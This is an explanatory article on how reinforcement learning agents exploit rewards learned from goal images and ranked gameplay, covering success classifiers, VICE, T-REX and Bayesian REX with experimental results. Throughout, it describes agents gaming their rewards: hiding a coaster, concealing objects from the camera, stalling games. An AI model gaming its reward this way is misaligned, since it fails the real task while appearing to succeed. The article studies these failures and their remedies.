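# How reinforcement learning agents exploit rewards learned from observations when they leave the training data

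## Rewards learned from observations, and why they fail outside the data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At every step the agent observes a state of its environment, such as a screen of a video game or a camera image of a robot's workbench. It takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The rule by which the agent chooses actions is its policy. Written out, a policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s, and training adjusts those probabilities to raise the expected total

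J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards of successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Writing a reward by hand is harder than it looks. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. With a physical robot, there is often no existing score to use as a reward. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out that a reward for putting a book on a shelf needs extra sensors or a purpose-built perception system.

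An observational reward is a reward function learned from recordings of states or images, such as photographs of a finished task, gameplay footage or videos of people at work. These recordings show what success looks like, but they don't include action labels or rewards. The true reward is the measure of what the designers want, such as game score or task success. Researchers use it to evaluate the agent but hide it from the agent during training.

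### The two-step recipe

Engineers first fit a function, nearly always a neural network, to the recordings. Then they run reinforcement learning with the network's output in place of the reward. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, call the two steps reward inference and policy optimization. There are five main ways to turn recordings into a score:

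- A goal classifier learns to tell images of the finished task from other images, and the reward is the logarithm of its probability of success, as in the work of Singh and colleagues.
- With ranked recordings, Brown and colleagues fit a network whose scores, summed over a recording, come out higher for the better of two recordings.
- Frame order serves Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, whose network estimates how far apart in time two video frames lie and rewards each step by the estimated advance.
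- Prediction likelihood is the choice of Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*: the reward is the log-probability that a model trained on expert videos gives to the next frame.
- For video-text match, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MINEDOJO*, train a model on narrated Minecraft videos and use it to score how well a 16-frame clip fits a written instruction.

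Each of these scores depends on an assumption about the recordings. For example, frame-order methods treat later frames of a successful demonstration as closer to completion, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*.

A frozen reward is a learned reward that stays fixed while the policy trains on it. The usual alternative is a discriminator, a classifier that keeps training alongside the policy to tell recorded expert states from the policy's own.

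### What the fit leaves open

Fitting a network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss summed over recorded examples. A state missing from the recordings adds no term to that sum. Two networks with the same outputs on every recorded state therefore have the same loss, even if their outputs differ wildly on a missing state. Which of them training produces depends only on the network's built-in tendencies.

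The state distribution of the recordings is how often each state occurs in them. A policy also has a state distribution, which shifts as the policy learns. An off-distribution state is absent from the data used to learn the reward, or very rare in it. *Deep SPI* (2025), which concerns learned models of whole environments, states that such a model is guaranteed to be accurate only on average, and only over the experience it was learned from.

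The network outputs a number for an off-distribution state without marking the state as unfamiliar. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions and applies one affine map (a weighted sum plus a constant) within each. The outermost regions are unbounded, so the network keeps applying the map of its last region far from the data, as Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exactness at Inference*.

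*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class approaches 100 percent as almost any input is scaled up. The proof assumes that the weights meet a mild condition and that inputs can grow without bound. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly cover rewards computed from images. The same paper shows that radial basis function networks, which compare an input with stored examples, give nearly equal confidence to every class far from the data.

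Some evidence points the other way. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets and found that outputs on unfamiliar inputs often move toward a constant, which is close to the best prediction possible without using the input. If a reward network trained with squared error behaved the same way, it would give unfamiliar states roughly the average reward in its training data, so an agent that could earn more in familiar states would have little reason to leave them.

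This drift toward a constant has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to mislead a classifier, its outputs were further from the constant than on ordinary digits. When they added speckled noise to photos of faces, a network that estimates age gave higher ages, possibly because it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. A learned reward may well give a typical unfamiliar input a score near the constant, but reinforcement learning does not sample typical inputs, because it trains the agent to reach the ones that score highly.

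### Errors and search

How much harm a scoring error does depends on whether and how the agent reaches the states where it occurs. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) fitted a reward network for a small grid world in which an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block. They trained it on recorded true rewards, but the lesson also applies to rewards learned from observations. The network wrongly learned to give a high score whenever no goal block was visible, which in the training data happened only when the agent was standing on the goal. Erasing the goal from the image produced a score close to 1. Yet a policy trained on this reward did about as well as one trained on the true reward, because the agent could not erase goals. Michaud and colleagues observe that if the grid world contained an object that removes goals, the agent would head for that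 object and earn no true reward.

An agent can also run into an error in the learned reward by chance. Escontrela and colleagues trained a video model on expert videos of the Atari game Pong in which the opponent never scored. When the opponent scored during the agent's training, the scoreboard displayed a digit that was new to the model, the reward became noisier, and the agent's play grew erratic. Covering the scoreboard made play steadier. The agent gained nothing from the unfamiliar digit, so it had no incentive to make it appear.

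Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when high reward follows them, so an agent that reaches a state whose learned reward is too high will return to it. If the learned reward is too low, the agent simply stops visiting the state. For this reason, Singh and colleagues attribute the problems with goal classifiers to false positives. *Deep SPI* gives a hypothetical example in which a model assigns a reward of 20 to a state whose true reward is negative, and a policy trained on the model goes straight to that state. An agent exploits a learned reward when it gets more of that reward by taking advantage of its errors rather than by doing the task.

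A toy calculation shows why the amount of search matters. Suppose the best familiar state has a true value of 1 and the learned reward scores it correctly. Every unfamiliar state has a true value of 0, but the learned reward scores it with a random error, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The agent ends up in whichever reachable state scores highest.

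| Unfamiliar states within reach | Average of the largest error | Chance that an unfamiliar state wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 99% |

When the agent can reach 100 unfamiliar states, it almost always stays in the familiar one. When it can reach 10,000, it almost always leaves the data, its learned score rises from 1 to about 1.16, and its true reward falls from 1 to 0. The reward function is the same in both cases. A tester who drew unfamiliar states at random would find that their scores average 0, which matches their true reward, and would have to draw more than 2,000 on average to see one above 1. A more accurate reward function would still help. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.2, the largest of 10,000 would average only 0.77, and the agent would again almost always stay in the familiar state.

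Real errors are correlated, not independent. Neighbouring video frames have similar errors, and the grid-world network was wrong about every image without a goal for the same reason. Ten thousand similar images may give only a few dozen separate chances of a high error, or a single mistaken rule may cover a whole region that is easy to reach. The table therefore shows only the effect of wider search and cannot be used to predict what a real agent will do.

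The example also guarantees a bad outcome by placing all of the value in familiar states and all of the error in unfamiliar ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a milder case, in which each option's measured score is its true value plus an error. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) Normally distributed errors do little damage in this case, because options with high scores still tend to have high values. The damage becomes severe when very large errors are more common than very large values, because higher scores then go with lower values among the top scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the two patterns regressional and extremal Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart is the ordinary shortfall from an imperfect correlation, while extremal Goodhart, which includes the toy agent that leaves its data, occurs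 when optimization pushes past the range in which the correlation holds at all.

Optimization pressure is the amount of search for high learned reward, which increases with more training steps or more candidates. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, conclude from a survey of 114 methods that the accuracy a reward needs grows with this pressure. Picking the best of several finished runs requires only that the reward rank them correctly. Training a policy on the reward requires much more accuracy, because the policy moves toward runs that look successful but fail.

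*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a learned model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable once the set of policies is large, and derives the corresponding claim for rewards as a special case. The proof shows that some policies are ranked wrongly, but not that training ever reaches them, and the grid-world agent shows that it need not.

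Engineers can reduce the pressure by keeping the policy close to its starting point, the reference policy. They subtract from the learned reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the two policies. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). This practice is common with language models, where continued optimization of a learned reward can make the true reward fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies this effect, known as overoptimization.

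### Errors on the data and off it

Not every reward failure comes from leaving the training data. The CoastRunners score, which had no training data, was an exact measure of the wrong thing. A learned reward can also be wrong about the states it was fitted to. Liu and colleagues describe a video in which a robot hand reaches for a drawer four steps before the end and draws back from it one step before the end. The two frames look identical, so a network that sees one frame at a time can only predict the average for both, 2.5 steps from completion. More videos of the same kind would not correct this error. Liu and colleagues propose showing the network several past frames at once.

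Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, make a similar distinction between misspecified rewards and rewards that give arbitrary values to unfamiliar scenes. In their example of misspecification, demonstrations of keeping a coffee cup away from a laptop may teach a robot to avoid laptops, when the person meant that liquids should stay away from electronics. In the other case, a reward learned from scenes with a paintbrush gives an arbitrary value to a scene with modelling clay. The two cases are not always easy to separate. The grid-world network matched its own data closely but used a wrong rule, and the difference was visible only on images the data lacked. By the definition used here, that is an off-distribution error because the wrongly scored states are missing from the data, even though the cause was that the data did not rule out the wrong rule.

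Leaving the data is not a fault in itself, because an agent must do so to outperform the people or programs recorded there. Brown and colleagues set out to beat poor demonstrators, and their agents often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration. This requires a learned reward that stays roughly accurate in states nobody recorded, which sometimes happens. In one set of Atari experiments, the best-performing policy on the game Breakout had left the data its reward was learned from. Agents fail when they go beyond the data and the learned reward no longer tracks performance on the task.

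To recognize such a failure, one has to know which recordings the reward was learned from, what the agent did, and how its score under the learned reward compared with its true reward. A poor result alone is weak evidence because, as Michaud and colleagues note, the reward may be bad, or reinforcement learning may have failed to find a good policy for a sound one. If the agent scores high on the learned reward but low on the true one, the learned reward is probably at fault. Zhang and colleagues also warn that an improved policy does not prove the reward faithful.

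One also needs evidence that the exploited states were off-distribution, and strange-looking behaviour is weak evidence of that. Kang and colleagues tested this directly by training a small classifier to tell the training data from the new data. They used its average confidence as a measure of distance, where 0.5 means the two are indistinguishable and 1 means they are perfectly separable. But the measure is also high when all the new data come from a small part of the training set, so an agent that keeps circling through a few familiar states could appear to have left the data.

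## Success classifiers trained on goal images

A success classifier is the goal classifier described earlier. A user supplies photographs of the finished task, such as a mug standing on a coaster, along with images in which the task is unfinished. For any camera image s the trained network outputs p(success | s), a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is its logarithm:

r(s) = log p(success | s).

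A score of 0.99 gives a reward of −0.01, a score of 0.5 gives −0.69, and a score of 0.01 gives −4.61, so the agent does best by reaching high-scoring states quickly and staying there. Singh and colleagues note that the logarithm of the score often rises smoothly as the robot nears the goal, which gives the agent some guidance before its first success. A classifier can also represent goals that no single image can fully show. In their bookshelf task, the robot could put a book into any empty slot, and the trained policy usually chose the nearest one.

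### How a policy fools a fixed classifier

How well a success classifier works depends largely on where its negative examples come from. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) trained a baseline classifier on success examples and an equal number of negatives from a random policy. A random policy rarely gets far, so these negatives include few of the states a trained policy could reach.

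Suppose someone trains a classifier to recognize when a robot has placed a mug on a coaster. Every negative image shows a bare coaster with the mug away from it, and every positive image shows the mug covering the coaster. The network can separate the two sets perfectly by checking whether the coaster's surface is visible. Neither set includes images in which the robot's arm hides the coaster, but under this rule they count as successes. Early in the robot's training, its arm passes over the coaster by chance and the reward jumps. The robot repeats the movement more often and eventually holds its arm over the coaster, ignoring the mug.

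A false success can earn more total reward than the real one even if the classifier scores it lower, because the agent may reach it sooner. Suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps and the reward at each step is the log of the classifier's score. The hidden coaster scores 0.95, the finished task 0.99 and everything else 0.01. Hiding the coaster takes 10 steps, and pushing the mug onto it takes 30. Ignoring discounting, the total reward is about −51 for hiding the coaster and −139 for doing the task, so even a policy that already knew how to push the mug would do better by hiding the coaster.

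*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) flipped some of the correct rewards at random and found that rewarding failures hurt learning more than leaving successes unrewarded.

Singh and colleagues conclude that preventing exploitation would require negatives covering the entire state space. Adding photographs of arms over coasters would fix one error, but the policy would then find another, and no user can photograph every way of failing. Taken literally, this condition is stronger than necessary. The grid-world agent described earlier did well on a badly flawed reward because it could not reach the states with the errors. Negatives are needed only for failures that the policy can reach and the classifier scores too highly, but nobody knows in advance which failures those are.

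### Using the policy's own states as negatives

Fu and colleagues let the policy find them. Their method, variational inverse control with events (VICE), repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Retrain the classifier to separate the success examples from those states, all of which count as negatives.
3. Train the policy on the updated reward.

VICE trains its policy and success classifier against each other, like the generator and discriminator in a generative adversarial network. The generator produces fake images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones.

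One round on the mug example shows the effect. The user has supplied 100 success images. The policy has learned to hide the coaster, so 90 of the 100 states recorded from it show the arm over the coaster. The classifier's best output for each kind of image is the share of examples of that kind that are positives. For the hidden coaster that share is 0 out of 90, though a real network might output 0.02. With that output, the reward for hiding the coaster falls from −0.05 to −3.91 per step, and the total for the attempt falls from −51 to −398. Pushing the mug still earns −139, so it is now the better choice.

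VICE adds negatives only from states the policy has already visited, so each new exploit receives high reward until the classifier is next retrained. The original version draws these negatives from the current policy alone, so an exploit the policy has abandoned could drop out of the training set and receive high reward again. Singh and colleagues draw negatives from the replay buffer, a store of the agent's past experience. They did this to reduce the robot time needed, but it also keeps old exploits among the negatives.

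### When the policy starts to succeed

VICE labels every state the policy visits as a failure, including the successful ones. If 50 of the 100 recorded states show the mug on the coaster, the best output for such images is 100/150, or 0.67, and the reward is −0.41. If all 100 do, and they look just like the user's photographs, the classifier can only guess, so the best output is 0.5 and the reward is −0.69. Successful states still get a much higher reward than failed ones, as long as the classifier keeps scoring failed states near 0.01. The 0.5 depends on balanced data. With five negatives for every positive, the best output would be 0.17.

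Fu and colleagues' exact formula separates the reward from this guessing. Their discriminator is

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the policy's known probability of taking action a, and p is the learned part. D equals 0.5 wherever p and π are equal, but p itself can still differ from one state to another, and the reward comes from p.

In practice the two sets of images never match perfectly. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that as the policy improves, a discriminator can tell the sets apart only by irrelevant details such as lighting. They tested this on a simulated lifting task, with expert demonstrations in place of goal images. The discriminator kept recognizing the demonstrations it had trained on, but it learned to reject other genuine successes, and its scores for expert demonstrations outside the training set fell as training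 continued.

Their remedy treats the policy's states as an unlabelled mixture in which a fraction η are successes. The loss on true failures can then be estimated without knowing which states they are:

(1 − η) × loss on failures = loss on all policy states − η × loss on success examples,

where each loss is the penalty for failing to classify those states as failures. With η set to 0.5, the discriminator kept accepting the unseen demonstrations, and the policy came close to the expert's performance. The true fraction changes as the policy improves, so a fixed η is only an approximation.

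Early in training the opposite problem arises, and the classifier can become nearly perfect while the policy is still poor. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) points out that telling goal images from a clumsy robot's images is much easier than reaching the goal. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple maze to show that such a classifier may give almost zero probability to every state the policy visits, so the policy gets no guidance on how to improve. Singh and colleagues soften their classifier by training it on blends of two images, with the labels blended to match. This helped in two of their three simulated tasks and slightly hurt in the third.

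Even an ideal VICE classifier learns a ratio that depends on how often each state appears among the user's examples. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) notes that maximizing this ratio therefore does not in general maximize the probability of future success.

### What the experiments found

Fu and colleagues compared the fixed classifier with VICE on three simulated tasks: steering a point through a maze, walking a four-legged "ant" to a spot three metres away, and pushing a cylinder with a robot arm. The maze and pushing tasks used camera images, while the ant task used joint angles and coordinates. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs. The VICE results are for the variant whose objective is success at every step. The last column shows results for an agent that received a reward of 1 inside the true goal region and 0 elsewhere.

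| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier the ant finished almost as far from the goal as it had started.

To avoid asking a user for thousands of examples, Singh and colleagues started with 80 images per task on a real robot and had it ask a person for more labels during training. At regular intervals, the robot showed the person the state that the classifier had scored highest since the last question, and the person marked it as a success or a failure. They also tried asking about the states where the classifier was least certain, a standard choice in active learning, but this worked less well. False positives are failures that the classifier scores highly, so asking about the highest-scoring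 states is a direct way to find them.

The person answered 25 questions for pushing a mug onto a coaster, 50 for draping a cloth over a box and 75 for shelving a book. That is less than half a percent of the states the robot visited. Success rates are from 10 trials:

| Task | Fixed classifier | Fixed classifier + questions | VICE | VICE + questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
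| Cloth | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

VICE alone failed completely on the mug task, so adding the policy's states as negatives is not always enough when success images are scarce. Individual results deserve some caution, because results varied widely between runs for both VICE alone and questions alone when Singh and colleagues ran each method five times in simulation from 10 goal images, and only the combination was consistent.

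Both papers attribute the fixed classifier's failures to exploitation, but they infer this only from the poor results. Neither shows a state that fooled the classifier, compares the learned score with true success, or measures how far the policy had moved from the training images. Poor results are weak evidence of exploitation because a reward that gives too little guidance could also cause them. The true success signal has no false positives to exploit, yet it also did worse than VICE on the ant and pushing tasks. In Singh and colleagues' simulated door-opening task, the fixed classifier and the true success signal both failed in nearly every run.

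The human answers are better evidence. Adding 25 of them to the fixed classifier raised success on the mug task from 0 to 60 percent, and adding 50 raised it from 0 to 100 percent on the cloth task. The questions were about the highest-scoring states, so false positives were probably a large part of the problem, though some answers may have helped by adding new examples of success.

Xu and Denil show agents exploiting a different kind of reward, a network trained on images labelled with the true reward. In their lifting task, the agent dropped the object and kept collecting high reward because its gripper was out of the camera's view. In a stacking task, it hid all the objects from the camera. They also trained a second network to recognize states where the reward was reliable, and it rejected the images with hidden objects. This is some evidence that the agent had left the training data.

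### Classifiers in later robot systems

Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) released *SERL*, a software package for training real robots with reinforcement learning. They warn that a policy can find "adversarial" states that the classifier wrongly rates as likely successes. They include VICE as a remedy but did not use it in their own experiments. Instead, they used a hand-written measure of position as the reward for circuit-board insertion, and an ordinary binary classifier for cable routing and for moving objects between bins. The policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each task.

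A fixed classifier can therefore work well, probably because of how the policies were trained. Each task began with 20 human demonstrations, and half of every training batch came from such earlier data, which drew the policy toward familiar routes to the goal. Training was also short, at 31 minutes for the cable and 105 minutes for the two policies that moved objects back and forth, so the policies had less chance to exploit the classifier's errors than they would over the millions of steps common in simulation.

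The successor system, HIL-SERL, relies on more human help. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) typically train each classifier on about 200 positive and 1,000 negative images, which take five minutes to collect by remote control. If the classifier makes mistakes, they add examples to correct those mistakes. During training, the classifier gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, while an operator watches and takes over when the robot gets into trouble. The policies reached 100 percent success on every task, including assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt.

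The classifiers generally scored above 95 percent on test images, but accuracy on recorded images does not measure how a classifier behaves on the states a policy learns to reach. Even a small error rate can matter over a long attempt. If a classifier wrongly accepted 5 percent of failed images, independently of one another, a failed attempt of 100 images would have a 99 percent chance of earning at least one false reward. Real errors cluster, which lowers that chance, and the results suggest that they did little damage here.

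Robot researchers still use this recipe. *HACTS* (2025) rewards a robot for closing a bin, using a classifier trained on about as many images as each one in HIL-SERL. *PAKT* (2026) trains its classifier on about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task, then freezes it. The negatives include near misses, such as a memory module that is only partly inserted or touching the wrong slot. These reduce false positives close to the goal, where a robot guided by demonstrations spends much of its time, but not in strange states elsewhere.

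A frozen classifier can also fail without any exploitation, because the scene changes. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) changed the scene twice while a robot was learning to push candy and to stow a medicine box. A frozen classifier's agreement with the operator's judgements fell to about 46 and 40 percent, on a scale where guessing gives 50. EvoHIL instead keeps retraining the classifier. It treats images the operator confirms as successes as positives and all others as provisional negatives. An unconfirmed image stays negative even if the classifier has just rewarded it, so the classifier's mistaken rewards cannot become positive examples. As in VICE, some real successes end up among the negatives. Under changed lighting, the full system succeeded in 93 percent of candy trials and 73 percent of box trials, compared with 70 and 47 percent without the retraining.

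Other recent methods combine a discriminator with a learned progress score, or replace the separate classifiers with one reward model trained on large video collections. In the real-robot experiments of *SLOPE* (2026), a human operator rather than a classifier judges success.

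## Atari rewards learned from ranked gameplay

A goal classifier needs pictures of the finished task, which many video games don't have. But someone who watches two recordings of a game can usually tell which player did better. Brown and colleagues developed Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which learns a reward from recordings ranked by such judgements.

### From a ranking to a reward

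The T-REX network takes four consecutive frames as its state s and outputs a reward r(s). Adding up these rewards over a recording τ gives its total, R(τ). When recording j ranks above recording i, the model gives that order the probability

P(j above i) = exp R(τⱼ) / (exp R(τᵢ) + exp R(τⱼ)),

and training lowers the sum of −log P over all ranked pairs. If the better recording has a total of 5 and the worse one a total of 3, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the totals are the other way round, the loss is 2.13.

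For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues used 12 recordings of an agent at different points in its training, ranked by game score. The true reward determines the order of the recordings, but the network never receives a score. They masked the score and number of lives on screen, and other counters in some games, so that the network could not learn to read them.

This is very little supervision, since twelve recordings form only 66 pairs and a full ranking of them carries less than 29 bits of information. To get more training examples, Brown and colleagues cut snippets of 50 to 100 frames from the recordings, making about 6,000 pairs for most games. They gave each snippet the rank of the recording it came from.

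The resulting agents outscored the best recording in seven of eight games. In the eighth, Hero, the agent scored 0 and the best recording 13,235. In Q\*bert, the agent learned to lure an enemy off the edge of the board repeatedly, which no recording showed, and scored 32,346 against the best recording's 800. The learned reward tracked the true score poorly in Q\*bert, so this success was probably partly luck.

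A ranking does not determine a unique reward. The two snippets in a pair have the same length, so adding a constant to the reward of every frame raises both totals equally and leaves the loss unchanged. A network that gives an uneventful frame +0.01 therefore fits as well as one that gives it −0.01, if the rewards of all other frames shift by the same amount. But an agent trained on the first network earns more reward by dragging the game out, while an agent trained on the second earns less. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constructs a small ranked dataset on which every best-fitting T-REX reward leads to a poor policy.

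In the Atari experiments, T-REX passes the network's output through a sigmoid, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so every extra step earns the agent some reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that, in a related method, agents with an always-positive reward failed every task tested and their episodes always ran to the time limit. In Pong, Brown and colleagues found that the T-REX reward favoured long games without a clear winner. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned Atari rewards from human comparisons of clips. They hid the ends of episodes from the agent because these are a subtle source of supervision.

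### Sampling many reward functions

Many reward functions can explain the same 66 comparisons, and T-REX picks one. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, instead draw a large sample of them. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), works as follows:

1. Train a network to summarize each state as 64 numbers, its features φ(s). The training combines the ranking loss with other tasks, such as estimating how far apart two frames are and predicting which action the player took. Bayesian REX therefore uses action labels, which T-REX does not.
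2. Freeze that network and define the reward as a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = w · φ(s). A reward function is now just a list of 64 weights.
3. Start from random weights and repeatedly propose a small change. Accept the change if the new weights explain the ranking at least as well, and otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods. Over many steps, this random walk visits weights in proportion to their probability given the ranking.
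4. Run the policy under evaluation 100 times and average its feature totals. Multiplying these averages by each sampled w gives one predicted return per reward function.

Because the last two steps need no further reinforcement learning, a laptop can generate 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes. Brown, Coleman and colleagues report the mean of a policy's predicted returns and their 5th percentile. The 5th percentile is a probabilistic worst case, since 95 percent of the sampled reward functions predict a return at least that high. The predictions are not in game points, so they are useful only for comparing policies on the same game.

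The method also rules out weights that give the lowest-ranked recording a negative total reward. This restriction is meant to produce rewards an agent can learn from, but it probably also favours functions that reward staying alive.

### Exploits that agents learned

In Beam Rider, the player steers a ship and shoots at approaching enemies. A policy trained on an earlier version of Bayesian REX, which lacked some of the extra feature-training tasks, learned to press left and right repeatedly. This kept the ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes, where it could survive for a very long time.

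Brown, Coleman and colleagues don't report this policy's score under the reward it was trained on. They used the final version of the method to evaluate its first 2,000 steps and 2,000 steps of a policy trained on the true score. The left-right policy had a predicted mean of 28.8, a worst case of 10.2 and a true score of 2.2, compared with 36.7, 19.5 and 2,135 for the other policy. The final version ranked the two correctly, but it predicted a mean return for the left-right policy that was 78 percent of the other policy's, even though its true score was 0.1 percent as high. If its predicted return kept growing at the same rate per step, the left-right policy would pass 36.7 after about 2,550 steps.

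Brown and Niekum (2019) give a fuller comparison of learned and true reward in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, the workshop version of the method. They trained a Beam Rider policy on the average of the sampled reward functions and compared it with the best of four checkpoints, which are copies of an agent saved partway through training on the true score.

| Beam Rider policy | Predicted mean | Worst case | Steps | True score |
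|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the learned reward | 97.4 | 61.2 | 8,228 | 879 |
| Best checkpoint | 20.7 | 9.6 | 2,963 | 2,619 |

The trained policy collected almost five times the checkpoint's predicted reward but only a third of its true score. It also scored below the best recording's 1,332. Its games lasted 2.8 times as long as the checkpoint's, and it earned 1.7 times as much predicted reward per step, so longer survival explains only part of the gap in predicted reward. The worst case did not reveal the problem. Brown and Niekum do not describe how this policy played, so it may or may not be the left-right policy.

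A variant of T-REX creates its own rankings by adding random actions to an imitation of the player, on the assumption that more randomness means worse play. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) report in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that agents sometimes stayed at the start screen, where they could collect small rewards almost indefinitely. They corrected this by adding four 500-step recordings of doing nothing to each game's data and ranking them last. They give no figures for how often it happened.

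### A do-nothing policy written by hand

To test whether long games alone could earn a high predicted return, Brown, Coleman and colleagues wrote a policy that does nothing. No agent learned this policy, so the test shows that a behavior can earn a high predicted return but not that training would produce it. In Beam Rider, the policy scored 0 and lasted 99,994 steps, until the emulator's time limit. Its mean predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best checkpoint, which lasted 2,965 steps and had a true score of 2,587.

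The do-nothing policy earned a higher return than the checkpoint because its game lasted longer. The checkpoint earned about 0.019 per step, 19 times the do-nothing policy's rate of about 0.001, but the do-nothing game lasted 34 times as long. At a constant rate, the do-nothing policy would have needed about 56,000 steps to match the checkpoint's return, and it would have earned only about 3 if its game had stopped at 2,965 steps, the length of the checkpoint's game.

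The worst-case return revealed the problem with the policy: it was −1,557.1, compared with 31.5 for the checkpoint. That is only about −0.016 per step, but the game lasted 99,994 steps. Some of the sampled reward functions gave an idle step a slightly positive reward and others a slightly negative one, and these small differences added up over the game.

The same test on the other games gave mixed results. The true score of doing nothing was 0 in all of them.

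| Game | Steps: do nothing / best checkpoint | Predicted mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 99,994 / 2,965 | 102.5 / 57.6 | −1,557.1 / 31.5 |
| Seaquest | 99,994 / 2,265 | 2,471.6 / 55.8 | 842.5 / 25.3 |
| Breakout | 7,000 / 1,021 | 41.2 / 13.9 | 1.0 / 6.2 |
| Enduro | 3,322 / 3,888 | 245.9 / 526.2 | −31.7 / 192.9 |
| Space Invaders | 504 / 848 | 18.8 / 150.5 | 3.8 / 63.8 |

Doing nothing had the higher predicted mean only in the three games where it lasted much longer than real play. In Space Invaders, enemy fire soon ends the game for a player who stands still. In Seaquest, doing nothing earned about 0.025 per step, the same as the best checkpoint, so the difference in their predicted means comes entirely from game length.

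In a separate test, one of the researchers played Space Invaders in several deliberately odd ways. Hiding behind a barrier without shooting scored 0 points and lasted 938 steps, with a predicted mean of 83.0. Shooting only the aliens in two columns scored 315 points and lasted 728 steps, with a predicted mean of 56.2. When Brown, Coleman and colleagues held length constant by counting only the first 600 steps of each game, the predicted means became 32.4 and 34.6, which correctly ranks the higher-scoring game first.

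A reward learned from ranked gameplay can easily end up rewarding survival, because better players usually survive longer. The four Beam Rider checkpoints rank in the same order by game length as by score. Brown, Goo and Niekum trained agents with a reward of only +1 per step. In Beam Rider, the resulting agent scored 5,584, more than twice the score of their best demonstration. In Seaquest and Enduro, where an agent can prolong the game by doing nothing, the same reward produced scores of 1 and 0.

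The Beam Rider result also suggests that an agent may not find an available exploit during training. A player who does nothing in Beam Rider can last until the time limit, so no policy could earn more from a reward of +1 per step. The agent learned to play anyway. Agents trained on the final Bayesian REX rewards also played Beam Rider well, scoring more than 5,500.

### A good policy that looked risky

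In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break rows of bricks. The best of the 12 recordings scored 32. An agent trained on the single most probable reward function scored 401, so it must have reached states that no recording contained. Its predicted mean was 98.2, the highest of any policy tested, but its worst case was −370.2. The do-nothing policy, which never released the ball and scored 0, had a worst case of 1.0, so choosing between the two by worst case would have favored doing nothing.

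Brown, Coleman and colleagues explain that no recorded game reached the top rows of bricks, so the ranking could not rule out a reward function under which the player should hit only the lower rows. They then added one game by each policy to the ranked data, with the good policy's game first and the do-nothing policy's game last, and sampled the reward functions again.

| Breakout policy | Predicted mean: before → after | Worst case: before → after |
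|---|---|---|
| Trained policy (true score 401) | 98.2 → 606.8 | −370.2 → 289.1 |
| Do nothing (true score 0) | 41.2 → −5.0 | 1.0 → −13.5 |

A poor worst case therefore indicates that a policy is unfamiliar, whether it is good or bad. Someone who can recognize good play still has to look at the policy and rank it. Two games were enough here, but both were examples of the policy in question, so the result doesn't show how the reward functions would judge other unfamiliar policies.

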